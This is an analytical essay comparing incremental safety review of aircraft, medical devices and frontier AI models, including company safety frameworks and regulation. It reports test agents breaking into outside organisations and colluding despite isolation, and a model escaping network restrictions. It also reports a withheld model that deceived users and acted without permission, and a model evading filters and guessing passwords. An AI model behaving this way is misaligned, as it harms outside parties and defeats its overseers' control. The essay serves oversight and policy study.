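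Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can operate a safety-critical function without a command from the crew, and about how it can fail. The Act also directs the FAA to work with foreign regulators on the rules for changed aircraft. The disclosure requirement directly addresses the FAA's ignorance of MCAS, but it does less about cumulative effects, since an agency can know about every change and still judge them one at a time.

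### A hip with 95 ancestors

In the United States, a company can often sell a medical device without showing directly that it is safe and effective. Under *510(k) clearance*, the company instead shows the FDA that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the *predicate*. Once the FDA clears the new device, another company can then use it as a predicate, so the baseline moves with each clearance.

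In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced this process for the ASR XL, a DePuy artificial hip in which a metal ball moves in a metal cup. DePuy recalled it in 2010 after too many patients needed a second operation. The researchers followed its predicates back more than five decades and found 95 devices, including 52 kinds of hip socket. Many predicates in the 510(k) system had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and doctors had stopped using some of them because of poor results.

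The ASR XL was the first hip implant to combine a porous surface for bone to grow into, a metal-on-metal joint and a very large ball. Its clearance relied on comparing selected features with those of earlier devices, which provides little evidence about how the features work together. For example, the amount of metal that wears off a joint may well depend on the size of the ball, so a large plastic-lined hip and a small metal-on-metal one could both be safe and still be little evidence that a large metal-on-metal one is safe.

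The moving baseline would be a problem even if the FDA required a clinical trial of every new device against its predicate. As an invented example, suppose 5 per cent of patients with the original hip need a second operation within a fixed period, and each new generation raises this rate by 3 per cent of its previous value. The second generation's rate is then 5.15 per cent. A trial would need about 335,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. After 20 new generations the rate is about 9 per cent, though each trial against the predicate would probably have shown no significant difference. A trial of the latest hip against the original would need only a little over 600 patients in each group.

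A fixed baseline is therefore safer and costs less to test against. The best baseline may be the most successful hip implant that surgeons currently use, since the original could be out of date or have been poor from the start. A moving baseline is harder to correct under 510(k) than for the small reactor changes the NRC handles under Regulatory Guide 1.174. NRC officials have an estimate of each increase in risk and could add them up, but under 510(k) often nobody has measured the increase.

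The FDA eventually ordered the manufacturers of metal-on-metal hips to study patients who already had the implants. It issued the order in May 2011, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012). This was better than nothing, but removing an implanted hip is harder than stopping a drug.

### Assessing changes in advance

The FDA can now assess some changes to devices that use artificial intelligence before the manufacturer makes them. Developers often update these devices after the first sale. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again for each one, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains.

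The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). A December 2024 version had already extended the scheme from machine learning to AI in general, according to Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025). A plan includes a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. In the assessment, the company should consider how the changes affect one another and what they would do together. No 510(k) comparison required this for the ASR XL.

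Suppose a company wants to sell software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans, and expects to retrain it for new types of scanner. Its plan might specify the data for retraining, the set of scans for testing, and a rule that the company will release an update only if the software finds at least 95 per cent of the strokes in that set. The FDA can examine all this before the first sale. It is judging the test that the updated software must pass, so it doesn't have to guess what that software will look like.

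A fixed minimum like this stops small losses from adding up over many updates. The scheme also keeps the baseline fixed for competitors, because a company whose predicate is a device with such a plan must compare its own product with the version the FDA originally authorised, before any of the planned changes.

The plan can cover only changes the company can foresee and describe, and the device must keep its intended use. The company would need a new application for its stroke software to look for tumours as well. This limit is useful. If Boeing had needed a similar plan for MCAS and had listed only high-speed settings, it would have had to go back to the FAA to extend the system to low speed.

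A more serious weakness is that the FDA approves the test before anyone has results from it. If the test scans include few elderly patients, every update can pass while the software gets worse at finding strokes in the elderly. With separate applications, an FDA reviewer would at least have several chances to notice. The agency should periodically check how updated devices perform in hospitals and reopen the plan if their performance differs much from the test results.

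### The defence of judging changes one at a time

An authority that reassessed everything after every change would soon have no time for anything else. At the time of the expert review of the 737 MAX, the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, and was responsible for five families of airliner. The Boeing unit that did delegated work for the office had about 1,500 people. With those numbers, the office could not have reviewed the whole plane for each new part, and trying to would probably have taken engineers away from the parts that needed their attention.

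Tiering saves work in the same way. If an agency has already studied how oil affects a marsh, it gains little by repeating the analysis for each well, and the Council on Environmental Quality still supported tiering after the spill. The exemptions also had a reasonable basis. MMS said that before it adopted the exemption, its staff had written hundreds of environmental assessments of oil and gas plans in the central and western Gulf, and that none had found a need for a full environmental impact statement (quoted in ProPublica's *A Mystery*).

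Experience with a proven design is also valuable. Engineers know a lot about an airliner that has flown for decades, including faults that nobody predicted, whereas a completely new one may have faults that no assessment finds. Boeing argued that making the MAX differ from the previous model could confuse pilots who flew both. This concern is sensible, but it assumed that MAX pilots would have flown the older plane. Air Canada had never bought a 737 before the MAX, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the new model.

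Aviation has an excellent safety record. The review's chairman noted that the world had averaged one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and that only one airline passenger had died in the United States in more than ten years. Much of that flying was in planes developed step by step from older ones. The figures are strong evidence that incremental review usually works. They don't show whether it works better than reviewing the whole aircraft, because they don't separate modified designs from new ones.

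A good record is weaker evidence when the feared accident is rare. MMS noted in its 2000 assessment that companies had started 901 deepwater wells in the Gulf by the end of 1995 without a major blowout. By the rule of three, that record could not exclude a rate as high as one major blowout per 300 wells. Companies drilled roughly 2,850 more deepwater wells by 2010, which at that rate would have meant nine or ten major blowouts. There was only one disaster on the scale of Macondo, so the true rate was probably much lower. But MMS could not have known this from the record it had, nor could it have used that record to estimate how much damage a blowout would do.

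Even the FDA's stricter alternative to 510(k), called premarket approval, does not always involve a randomised trial, according to Rita Redberg, the senior author of the hip study (UCSF (2013)). Requiring a trial for every new screw would be wasteful, but the case for one is much stronger when an artificial hip stays in the body for decades and combines features no earlier hip has combined.

Incremental review therefore seems reasonable for a small change to a well-understood design, if somebody checks whether the earlier assessment still applies. The check can be quick if the authority has published its assumptions, as suggested earlier for German permits. At Macondo, a reviewer would only have needed to compare two spill sizes. On the 737 MAX, an engineer would have needed to notice that a system assessed only at high speed now also operated at low speed.

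## Which stages of AI development are assessed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the industry's early safety frameworks focused mainly on deploying completed models, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*. A review before release does not protect outsiders from harm a model causes during earlier testing. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during the companies' own tests.

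### From computing power to published weights

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It consists mainly of *weights*, the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training and that determine how the model responds. Developing one takes roughly eight steps. Many of these steps aren't yet stages in the strict sense, because the developer doesn't need anyone's permission to begin them.

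| Step | What happens | How harm could begin | What is hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing computing power | The company buys or rents chips and data centres | Hardly at all through the model, which does not exist yet | The spending, though the chips can train other models |
| Pre-training | The model learns to predict text from a huge collection | Someone steals the weights | The theft |
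| Reinforcement learning | The model attempts tasks, and training rewards good results | The model reaches computers outside the company | Damage to outsiders |
| Internal testing | Testers look for dangerous abilities, sometimes with safeguards switched off | The model attacks a real target instead of a simulated one | Damage to outsiders |
| Internal use | Employees use the model for real work | The model leaks data or sabotages code | Sabotage that nobody notices |
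| Limited release | Chosen customers get access | A customer misuses the model | Harm already done |
| General release | Anyone can use the model on the company's terms | Many people look for ways round the safeguards | Harm already done |
| Publishing the weights | Anyone can download and alter the model | Users remove the safeguards | The publication itself |

Pre-training is a little like building the bleach plant, because a model that is only learning to predict text does nothing in the outside world. Unlike a half-built plant, though, the model can be stolen, and a thief who copies the weights has a working model. Reinforcement learning is more like filling the tanks for the first time, because developers often let the model write and run programs as it learns. If the *sandbox*, the sealed-off environment where it works, has a flaw, the model can affect other people's computers.

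A company can usually switch off a model on its own machines. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI can now stop its research models from producing output within 35 seconds of an order. It could not do this to a stolen copy.

One model's faults can also spread to another. A model found to be *misaligned*, meaning that it acts against its developer's intentions, may already have written training examples for a second model or graded that model's work. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI advises developers to track such uses so that they can undo the effects.

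The steps also overlap. Employees may use one version of a model while others are still testing it, and a developer can put the same pre-trained model through several rounds of reinforcement learning. A judgement made after pre-training may therefore have to cover several later products.

### What triggers an assessment

The first company frameworks included checks during training. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development as well as deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

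Anthropic and OpenAI timed their tests by *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the training methods. Tripling both increases effective compute ninefold. Anthropic tested after every fourfold increase. OpenAI's first framework called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A company that increased effective compute 64-fold would have had to test three times under Anthropic's rule and six times under OpenAI's.

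Anthropic also set a limit of three months between tests, but found that this pushed its teams to test more often and less thoroughly. It lengthened the interval to six months in 2024 and rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, ties the timing of assessments mainly to the calendar and to deployment. The company publishes an assessment called a Risk Report every three to six months. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly, it must analyse that model too.

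Another trigger covers models that only employees use. If Anthropic determines that such a model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, through serious misalignment or by automating research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, so employees may be using the model throughout. None of these triggers requires an analysis before a training run. Anthropic does promise to delay development in some cases, such as when it clearly leads its competitors and is about to have a model that could automate its research.

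When OpenAI requires safeguards depends on how dangerous a model's abilities are. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes *High* capability, which could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, from *Critical* capability, which could create new ones. A model with High capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. For a model with Critical capability, the *Preparedness Framework* also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

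Google DeepMind tests its models for early signs of dangerous abilities. When a model reaches an alert threshold, company councils must review and approve a response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong. In September 2025 the company extended its pre-release reviews to cover large-scale internal use of models that are highly capable at AI research.

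The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life. They run lighter tests at *trigger points* they choose, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute or when a wider group of users gets access. They must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the European market. OpenAI reconsiders its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and must revise them if further training changes a model's abilities, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

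California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and mostly requires disclosure. A large developer must explain publicly how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also send summaries of its internal-use assessments to the state's emergency office, normally every three months. The law does not give the state power to stop a training run. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with the Californian and European rules, covers released models and "in some cases" internal ones.

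| Framework | What triggers an assessment | What it must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The calendar; release of a much more capable model; a finding that an internal model is much riskier | Threats, abilities and safeguards, and whether the benefits justify the risk |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High capability before release; Critical capability during development | Whether safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm |
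| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | An alert threshold; release; some large-scale internal use | The response plan and the case that the risk is acceptable |
| EU Code of Practice | Trigger points chosen by the developer; entry to the European market | Serious risks over the model's whole life |
| SB 53 | Release; a regular schedule for internal use | Catastrophic risk, including a model's evasion of oversight |

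Company policies typically provide for tests during training as well as before and after deployment, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. But a developer does not necessarily have to pass a test during training before it can continue. None of the five frameworks requires a developer to get outside approval before it starts training a model, and in most of them the developer decides whether a trigger has been reached.

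### Harm before release

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, *agents* that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. (An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools.) Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

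METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It disclosed a fourth case on 9 September, The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports. By then it had also emerged that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website in the spring and used it as a message board, and that OpenAI officials had known for weeks without disclosing it.

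On 20 September, an OpenAI research model bypassed network restrictions during training and gained limited internet access. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

No reported harm from these incidents has reached the scale that the frameworks call catastrophic. Companies also test models they have already released, so some of the breaches may have come after release. But the incidents are strong evidence that a model can harm outsiders during training and testing. They also weaken the case for waiting for better evidence, because the tests that produce it can be risky themselves. Testers sometimes learn how well a model can hack by letting it try. In the earlier calculation, the pilot lost much of its value once it could cause the damage itself.

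OpenAI's thresholds took effect too late to help. The company first rated a model, GPT-6 Astra, Critical in cybersecurity in September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In July, therefore, no OpenAI model had triggered the rule on safeguards during development through its cybersecurity rating. A model can evidently be capable of breaking into another company before its developer puts it in the highest category.

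OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring before release had concentrated on internal use and frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest activities, and had not covered every other run in which models used tools. The Hugging Face attack came from an evaluation, which was neither of these. The risk seems to have gone partly uncounted because OpenAI was monitoring the stages before and after evaluation.

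In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It also extended its monitoring to all tool-using evaluations of models above a certain capability. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A review of the release stage alone would omit this considerable use of computing power, which is part of running the tests safely.

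### A safety case before more training

OpenAI argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

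*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about deploying a system, but an argument about training has to cover a model that doesn't fully exist yet. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested a similar argument, in which developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop.

The proposed case would describe how the developer avoids rewarding bad behaviour, contains the model, and monitors what it does. For example, the developer would check training tasks for loopholes that let a model score well without doing the work. It would also record the agents' actions in logs that nobody could alter later. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so internal use and release need separate assessments.

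Several senior managers, including a research manager, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would also be held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews, according to IT之家. Letting any one reviewer veto the run is a strong protection against a manager who is attached to the project. But everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the model, like the gatekeepers in Cooper's Stage-Gate.

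A developer can argue for containment before it knows what the trained model will be like. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training because it is less certain at that stage that the model is aligned. OpenAI now thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access.

A sandbox's effectiveness still depends on the model inside it. OpenAI tests the sandbox by having teams of its strongest models try to escape, but a new model may become better at escaping than they are. The guidelines therefore recommend repeated tests with *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved partway through training, with a safety analysis before each test. This resembles raising a reactor's power in steps, and it seems better than trying to prove at the start that the sandbox will hold a finished model whose abilities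 nobody knows.

It is also unclear which runs need a safety case. The September proposal covers any frontier reinforcement learning run, whereas Altman said that OpenAI's practice covers runs it expects to increase capability significantly. The narrower rule depends on a forecast. If OpenAI expected a small improvement and got a large one, it would have trained the model without a safety case, even though the run needed one.

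By November OpenAI had divided its work into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must undergo a safety review before it can advance, and at each stage OpenAI checks whether the protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. These reviews provide a firm judgement on the next stage and close much of the gap between training and release, though a remaining weakness is that the company largely judges itself.

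OpenAI has begun to let outsiders check some of this work. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that on 16 November the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. The agreements don't give any outsider a veto. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They can publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information. The blogger thinks this falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

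### The model OpenAI did not release

In late September 2026, OpenAI also said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had already trained and had planned to release in October. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It was more deceptive, and wasn't always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside services when this might be unsafe.

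The decision shows that a release gate can stop a model even after the developer has paid to train it. It is weaker evidence that a company would refuse to release a model when much was at stake. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so it had a strong product to sell. Altman described the decision as part of normal business, since the model would not have been good for users. No customers depended on the unreleased model, so refusing to release it was much easier than withdrawing a drug like Makena.

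OpenAI also kept most of what it had made. It hoped to put the same pre-trained model through more reinforcement learning and use the result in later versions of GPT-6. A builder can't reuse a reactor on an unsuitable site in this way, so refusal wastes less work in AI development. But even if OpenAI blamed the later training for the problem, the next review should not treat the pre-trained model as harmless on that basis alone. Someone needs to check whether the faults come back.

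The refusal protected the public from a deceptive product, but it came after the company had taken all the risks of training and testing. It also doesn't settle whether employees may use the model. A company could have an excellent process for deciding what to release and still need separate permission for training, testing and internal use.

### Whether to assess before training

Governments have tried requiring early notice. From October 2023 until January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report their plans to train the largest models. The EU's AI Act still requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set amount of training compute. Developers can often work this out before training. Notice gives officials time to ask questions, but neither rule made developers wait for permission.

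In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the risk depends partly on whether developers are willing or required to hold a model back. His proposal would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they trained a new frontier model or used it internally. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training and internal use as well as release.

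He also suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. This would put a checkpoint before one kind of internal use, in which a fault in one model could affect the next.

The main objection to assessing a model before training is that nobody can forecast its abilities well enough. Anthropic once tried to allow for this with a margin. It tested a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and each test had to show that the model was at least a sixfold increase away from a dangerous level. If the forecast was right, the model would still be below the dangerous level at the next test. But if the dangerous level was only a threefold increase away, the model would reach that level before the next test.

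In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence. The company dropped the sixfold requirement in 2024. In its current policy, it says that it still can't specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has become dangerous, or which safeguards the model will then need. A regulator who demanded a firm forecast before training would probably get either a guess or an estimate so cautious that it ruled out most models.

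OpenAI has suggested a measure that is easier to forecast. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose that developers prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the N words (strictly, fragments of words) that actually came next, then

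perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/N), with n = N.

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would score lower. Perplexity tends to fall fairly smoothly as developers use more computing power in pre-training, which makes it a convenient trigger. But a model's skill at predicting text is only loosely related to the harm it could do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity would probably not have revealed the deception in GPT-6.1 Astra.

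Much of what a regulator needs to know before training doesn't depend on such a forecast. An inspector can check who has access to the weights, whether the training computers are cut off from the internet, and who has the authority to stop the run. In November, for example, Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to give itself more time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident or suspected incident prompted the delay.

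A regulator could also limit how far a developer goes beyond what it has already tested. The regulator might allow training up to four times the effective compute of the last model that passed, for example, and require new tests before the developer continued. The fialuridine investigators could have taken a similar precaution. The limit would need adjusting as training methods changed, and a small increase in compute could still produce an unexpected ability. But the regulator would learn of that ability sooner than if it waited for the finished model.

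The harm from delay is a more serious objection. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic argues in its policy that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. That is a better reason to apply a rule to every company at once than to have no rule. Such a rule wouldn't solve the problem of developers in other countries, which is partly why Amodei opposes a complete pause.

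Refusing to approve a training run should waste less than refusing to approve a finished reactor, because the company can use the chips for something else. The company would still lose time, and it may have borrowed heavily expecting a new product. The pressure Justice Douglas described could therefore begin when the company commits to the data centres, before there is any model to assess.

Some critics think assessment before training is too weak. Common Dreams reports that AI safety experts doubt Amodei's proposals would stop the most dangerous advances, and that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Others think the proposals go too far, or distrust their source. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Federal legislation had largely stalled at the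 end of November, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that to change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

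## How the risk of successive AI models is counted

A developer could assess every model before training it and still lose track of the total risk, because it usually judges a new model by comparison. It may do less testing if the new model is only slightly more capable than the developer's earlier ones, or accept a danger that would exist anyway because of what other companies offer. Both comparisons can be sensible, but their baselines can change with every release.

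### Comparison with earlier models

Anthropic's policy of March 2025 called for a full assessment only when a model was "notably more capable" than the last fully assessed model. If three models in a row were each slightly better than the one before, Anthropic had to compare the third with the last fully assessed model, and the combined gain could trigger a new full assessment.

The current test is whether a released model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly. An analysis in a *system card*, the document the company publishes with each new model, counts, so the baseline could rise with every card even if each card mainly compared the new model with the one before. Anthropic limits this problem by covering all its released models in its regular Risk Reports.

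The 2025 text of the EU's Code of Practice lets a developer do a lighter assessment of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Roughly, the new model must bring no new kind of danger and score no higher on relevant tests, within a small margin of error. The developer then does not need independent outside evaluators. The reference model must generally have completed the full assessment, which makes it harder to build a long chain of light assessments.

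A moving baseline, which compares each release only with the risk left by the previous one, can let small increases add up to a large one. Suppose a rule allows any release that adds at most 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a given disaster, which starts at 1.0 per cent. Eight releases that add 0.3 points each would all pass, and the chance would rise to 3.4 per cent. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such disaster would be about 10 per cent at the original rate and 29 per cent at the new one. If assessors measured every release from the original 1.0 per cent, the second would fail because it would bring the total increase to 0.6 points. Someone would then have to decide openly whether its benefits justified a higher limit.

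### Comparison with competitors

In 2025 Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". That promise did not depend on what other companies did. The version in force since February 2026 allows a marginal risk analysis, in which Anthropic argues that its models look less risky given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

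Anthropic's promises to delay now depend partly on its competitors. The promises apply to models it calls highly capable, meaning models that could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay if necessary |
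| At least one such competitor can't | No specific promise to delay |

The first promise holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The last row follows from the conditions on the other two, and it describes a situation in which the public might especially want somebody to hold back. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its promises don't cover. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it could adopt it at similar cost, but it doesn't necessarily promise to delay while it does so.

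OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions are useful, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

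### What one company's decision changes

Suppose three companies finish equally capable models. If any one of these models is available, the yearly chance of a biological attack rises from 1 to 3 per cent, because an attacker needs only one. Once two companies have released theirs, the third adds no risk by releasing its own. If it held back, it would lose income, and perhaps the ability to do safety research on the most capable models, without making anyone safer. The third company should therefore base its decision on marginal risk, which measures what that decision changes, rather than on the total of 3 per cent.

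But each of the three can use this argument if it treats the other two releases as given. Each then concludes that it adds no risk, although together they have added two percentage points, an increase nobody has approved.

This is a mistake in the counting, and it doesn't arise if someone measures each increase at the time of release. Let r₀ be the risk before any release and r₁, r₂ and so on the risk after each one. Then

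(r₁ − r₀) + (r₂ − r₁) + … + (rₙ − rₙ₋₁) = rₙ − r₀.

In the example, the increases are two points, zero and zero, which add up to the right total. The total is wrong when companies assume releases that haven't happened yet. The first company to release might say that its competitors will release similar models within weeks anyway, and it could well be right, partly because they are making the same prediction about it.

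How much risk is counted therefore depends heavily on how "unavoidably" is read in Anthropic's definition. A single company may be unable to avoid the risk from its competitors' models, but a government could restrict all three companies at once. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that several developers measured risk relative to competitors and warned that this "could enable collective weakening of standards over time".

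The argument from availability is also weaker for accidents than for deliberate misuse. An attacker who can't use one company's model can use another's, but a model that escapes its developer's control adds to the total damage even if other companies have similar models. If five companies each had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of such an accident in a year, the chance of at least one would be about 2.5 per cent.

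### What Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5 with

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) compares the model with different predecessors depending on the danger.

| Danger | Main comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Acting against its developer's intentions | Fable 5, the most capable model on general release | No more capable overall, and no more worrying |
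| Helping to make new biological weapons | Mythos 5 | Similar or slightly better test scores, but less useful overall |
| Hiding its actions from monitors | Mythos Preview | Less successful, though better than some recent models |
| Speeding up AI research | Mythos 5 | About the same |

Each comparison with an earlier model may be fair, but a new model could pass several of them even if no single earlier model had the same combination of abilities. Regulators had a similar problem with metal-on-metal hip implants.

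Because of the comparison with Mythos 5, Anthropic also tested Opus 5 less. It judged that Opus 5 did not extend the range of dangerous biological abilities, so it ran only automated tests and left out sessions with expert testers and trials with human participants. But Opus 5 did at least as well as Mythos 5 on several of the automated measures. For example, on virology questions that included images, Opus 5 scored 0.59, Mythos 5 scored 0.56, and human experts averaged 0.22.

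Anthropic's evidence that Opus 5 was the weaker model came partly from a small experiment. Each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Anthropic ran an early version of Opus 5 twice. In one run, it gave up on part of the goal and produced 17 unranked designs. In the other, it produced no designs and gave no output for the last eight hours.

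The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, was unconvinced, because a competent user would not watch a model do nothing for eight hours. This is a good objection. Three runs are little evidence, and a trial with skilled users could have shown whether they could correct the problem, but this was one of the tests Anthropic had decided it didn't need. Anthropic did keep the previous Opus model's biological safeguards, so a wrong comparison would not have left Opus 5 unprotected.

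Comparing rates can also mislead, because the number of incidents grows as people use a model more, even if the rate stays the same. When employees used Opus 5, monitoring caught it trying to get round safety filters or network restrictions, or occasionally to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of its responses, a rate Anthropic says was comparable to that of Mythos 5. In one case, an early version that had been accidentally logged out of a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, 100 million responses would include 10,000 attempts.

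### From "very low" to "low"

The Opus 5 card rates the risk of serious harm from misaligned actions as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 had also rated the risk "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. The risk can evidently rise without the rating changing. If "very low" meant anything under 1 per cent, for example, the risk could rise from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent and keep the same rating.

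The rating in the Opus 5 card covers harm by "our models", so it describes Anthropic's models as a group as well as the new one. This makes it more useful as a running total but less useful for comparing one model with the next.

In August, Anthropic raised its rating for smaller hazards, such as models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions, from "very low" to "low" in its Risk Report, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). This seems to be much the same risk that the Opus 5 card had rated. Anthropic attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents, in which its models had attacked real organisations during tests.

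The risk rating was "very low" for Opus 5 and "low" for Opus 5.5, which came out on 22 September. Anthropic had already raised the rating before it released Opus 5.5, because of what it had learned about older models. The difference between the labels is therefore poor evidence that Opus 5.5 is more dangerous than Opus 5.

The change also raises a question about the earlier rating, because Anthropic had treated the similarity between Opus 5's behaviour and Mythos 5's as reassuring in the Opus 5 card, and Mythos 5 was one of the models in the incidents. When a developer learns that a reference model was riskier than it thought, it should reassess every model that passed by comparison with that model.

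### Reports on all of a company's models

A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's released models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that Anthropic has found to be much riskier than those in earlier reports. Anthropic must weigh the remaining risk against the benefits. It must also review any decisions since the last report to put these riskier models into internal use, taking into account what it has learned after making them.

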